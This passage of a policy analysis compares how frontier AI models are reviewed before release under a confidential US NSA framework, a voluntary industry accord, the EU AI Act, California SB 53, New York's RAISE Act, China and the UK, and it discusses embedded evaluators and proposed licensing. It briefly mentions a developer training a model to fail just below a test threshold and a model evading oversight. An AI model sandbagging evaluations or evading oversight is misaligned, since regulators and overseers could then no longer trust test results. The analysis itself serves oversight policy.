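- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- During the 30-day review, the developer limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it.
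- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

The limit on employees' access is the strictest of these terms, since it would slow internal deployment as well as release. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. By then, staff may have been using earlier versions for weeks, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, so the review would restrict internal use only after much of the work had been done.

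Excluding open-weight models from review leaves out the releases that developers cannot reverse. Without the exclusion, American officials could have invited American companies to submit these models before publishing the weights, though they still could not have reviewed a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The accounts differ on whether any companies have agreed to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies had not been allowed to photograph the document and were largely relying on memory. It also reported that the final version had no process for telling the public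 about harm a model caused before its release, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass, or to fail just short of the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA considers most useful. These risks don't justify hiding the procedure, including who takes part, how long a review lasts and what happens afterwards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needs to read the framework before it writes its own rules.

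### Who sets the standard and who applies it

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 paper from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. FAS sees this as a problem that publication would not solve. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice.

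Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark together, and the director has to consult several other officials. But the order gives none of them the power to overrule the director, and all of them work for the same administration. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws.

Liu proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. The agencies would still make the final decision. The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Under Liu's proposal, the National Institute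 of Standards and Technology would publish them.

The plan would make the assessors independent of AI companies but not of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money. It would still be an improvement because a second group of experts could find errors in the benchmark without making it public.

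### The September order and accord

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The safety commitments are in a separate accord that Trump and six AI companies signed the same day.

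The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

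Audits and board oversight can help, because a director who has to sign off on a risk assessment has a personal reason to read it. But a company that breaks the accord or declines a review under the June order faces only embarrassment. The export controls showed that the administration has harsher tools. A company may therefore cooperate with a voluntary process because it fears the consequences of refusing, which makes the process more effective but harder for anyone else to hold to account.

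### What the EU, California and New York require

The laws that apply to frontier developers impose firmer duties once a model passes their compute thresholds, but none requires a regulator to approve the model before release.

| | Testing before release | Internal models | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes. A company that follows the Code also reports its results by launch | Partly | The European Commission's AI Office, with outside evaluators under the Code | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
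| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments by launch, but choose the tests | Yes, for large developers | The Attorney General, mostly after the event | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | A new state office, with the Attorney General enforcing the law | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
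| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Only if the developer submits them | The NSA and other agencies | None |

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, and it explains how a company can meet the AI Act's duties. A company that signs the code must assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market and go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a report by launch, although a company acting in good faith can send a shorter one first and the rest up to 15 working days later. Independent evaluators must be involved too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still find another way to comply with the Act.

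The company defines "acceptable" for itself, so the Code resembles the companies' own safety policies, but with oversight by the Commission. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It would normally use these powers after release, because a provider doesn't have to wait for a response to its report before releasing the model.

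The EU's coverage of internal models is incomplete. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so notice may be due before training ends. The Code also calls for risk assessment during development. But the Act mainly regulates models on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The Act might therefore not cover Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, but it might if Anthropic used the model to build products it sells in Europe.

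California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risks of using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, so staff could use a model for nearly three months before the state hears about it. The public doesn't see these summaries.

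Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. The law does not specify which tests the developer must run or which results should stop a release. If a company weakens its framework, the state can enforce less, though the company must publish the change and its reasons. California's penalties are also modest. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine would be €600 million, while California could claim at most $1 million per violation.

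Legislators had considered stronger rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar ban, which the final version dropped. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom asked for a law based on evidence about how AI is developing, and that a working group's report led to SB 53. A California Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch".

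Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An early example supports this. In July the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing its Grok 4.5 model without the required transparency report. Outsiders can easily see that a report is missing, but it is much harder for them to see that a published report left out a bad result.

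*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, is more favourable to SB 53. It argues that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. In the report's view, SB 53 helps by producing evidence, since companies design their own safeguards and disclose why they think those safeguards work, while public bodies check their claims. But the report concludes that California must strengthen its system of evaluators, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

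California has yet to build the verification part of "trust but verify." The report's contributors know the subject well, partly because they move between the institutions involved. One author has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

Illinois went further on verification in July, when its governor signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of AI developers. Leading developers release new models every few months, so an annual audit will examine most models after their release. It can still show whether a company followed its own procedures, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to keep records.

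A federal law could replace much of this. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require outside audits and incident reports, according to EY (2026). It would also temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The bill could strengthen or weaken oversight, depending on which state duties it removed.

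### China and the UK

China requires a review before some releases. Since August 2023, its rules have required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators test these services before allowing them to launch. This makes China's system closer to licensing than anything in the EU or the United States.

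Most of the 31 risks in the technical standard for China's review concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy or commercial rights. A model could pass by refusing forbidden questions and still be very good at hacking. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they are a poor check on internal use. The registration rules did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is skilled at hacking.

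The UK has the opposite arrangement, with strong technical testing but no legal requirement. AISI examines models that companies choose to provide, and its work on GPT-5.6 led to fixes before launch. A developer can refuse AISI access, give it too little time for testing, or release a model despite a bad result. AISI's influence therefore depends on its reputation and on companies wanting its help.

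### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained much better access late in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

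OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two companies that study how models work, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

An evaluator who works inside a company can see failed experiments, earlier snapshots of a model and how staff use it, instead of having to infer everything from ten days with the finished product. The evaluator can also learn about models that the company never intends to release.

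The limits on publication still matter, as Anthropic showed when it removed evidence from METR's October study. Delaying a finding until after launch could do more damage than redacting it, because the finding could no longer affect the decision to release the model.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can only publish its findings, and the company can withdraw its access. An evaluator may hesitate to publish a harsh report if it could lose access as a result. A law could remove this pressure by guaranteeing access and requiring a regulator to respond to evaluators' findings.

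### Whether review delays defences

Any wait before release also keeps a model from people who would use it well. OpenAI objected to the GPT-5.6 preview on these grounds, saying that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders. The recall of Mythos 5 is a stronger example, because its users were Glasswing partners and even those on the approved list lost access for two weeks.

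The harm from a delay depends on who has to wait. If the government holds a model for 30 days before any trusted partner receives it, defenders start work a month later, but attackers may not be delayed, because they can use whatever open-weight model comes next. A 30-day hold would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the four- to seven-month lead that AISI estimated for closed models.

Reviewers can avoid most of the loss by working while the developer is still testing, or by giving the model to defenders and government testers at the same time. The June order permits a review of less than 30 days and encourages early access for infrastructure operators, so officials could use it this way. Asking companies for nearly finished models makes overlapping the work harder, because the developer has less left to do.

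Safeguards added after a review can also block legitimate work. Anthropic expected the new Fable 5 filter to block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls suit goods that inspectors can track by serial number, and that software has no equivalent. This is a good argument against enforcing a nationality rule on millions of users, but a weaker one against a review before launch, when the developer still controls every copy.

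### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

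The plan would write into statute a power that Commerce had based on export law. It would also apply that power earlier, to training and internal research, so it would cover unreleased models such as Model 2. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the two weeks Anthropic has adopted for itself. That would be enough time for a moderately sized trial with human participants, but probably not for one like the summer-long biology trial with 153 novices.

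David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Compliance has fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. A team of lawyers and testers costing $20 million a year would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.1% at one earning $20 billion. The leading companies also supply much of the expertise a regulator would need, so their methods may become the standard newcomers have to meet.

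Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their agreement could mean that the people who know the technology best are worried about it, or that the market leaders would all benefit from the same rules, but the agreement alone doesn't show which.

The details of a law would matter more than its supporters' motives. A waiting period that applies only to much stronger models would mostly burden the leading companies and give rivals time to catch up. A licence required of every developer would mostly burden smaller companies and help the leaders stay ahead. Revenue thresholds, public test procedures and assessors who take no money from developers would all make regulatory capture less likely. The secret August framework is closer to what Sacks warns about, because three leading companies commented on a draft that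 smaller ones could not read.

A government that can block a release also needs a rule for inconclusive tests, such as OpenAI's tests of Astra in August. If the law required developers to prove that a model was safe, the government could block almost any frontier model, because current tests can rarely rule out an ability. If the government instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, it would often have to wait until the model succeeded at a dangerous task in testing or caused harm outside testing.
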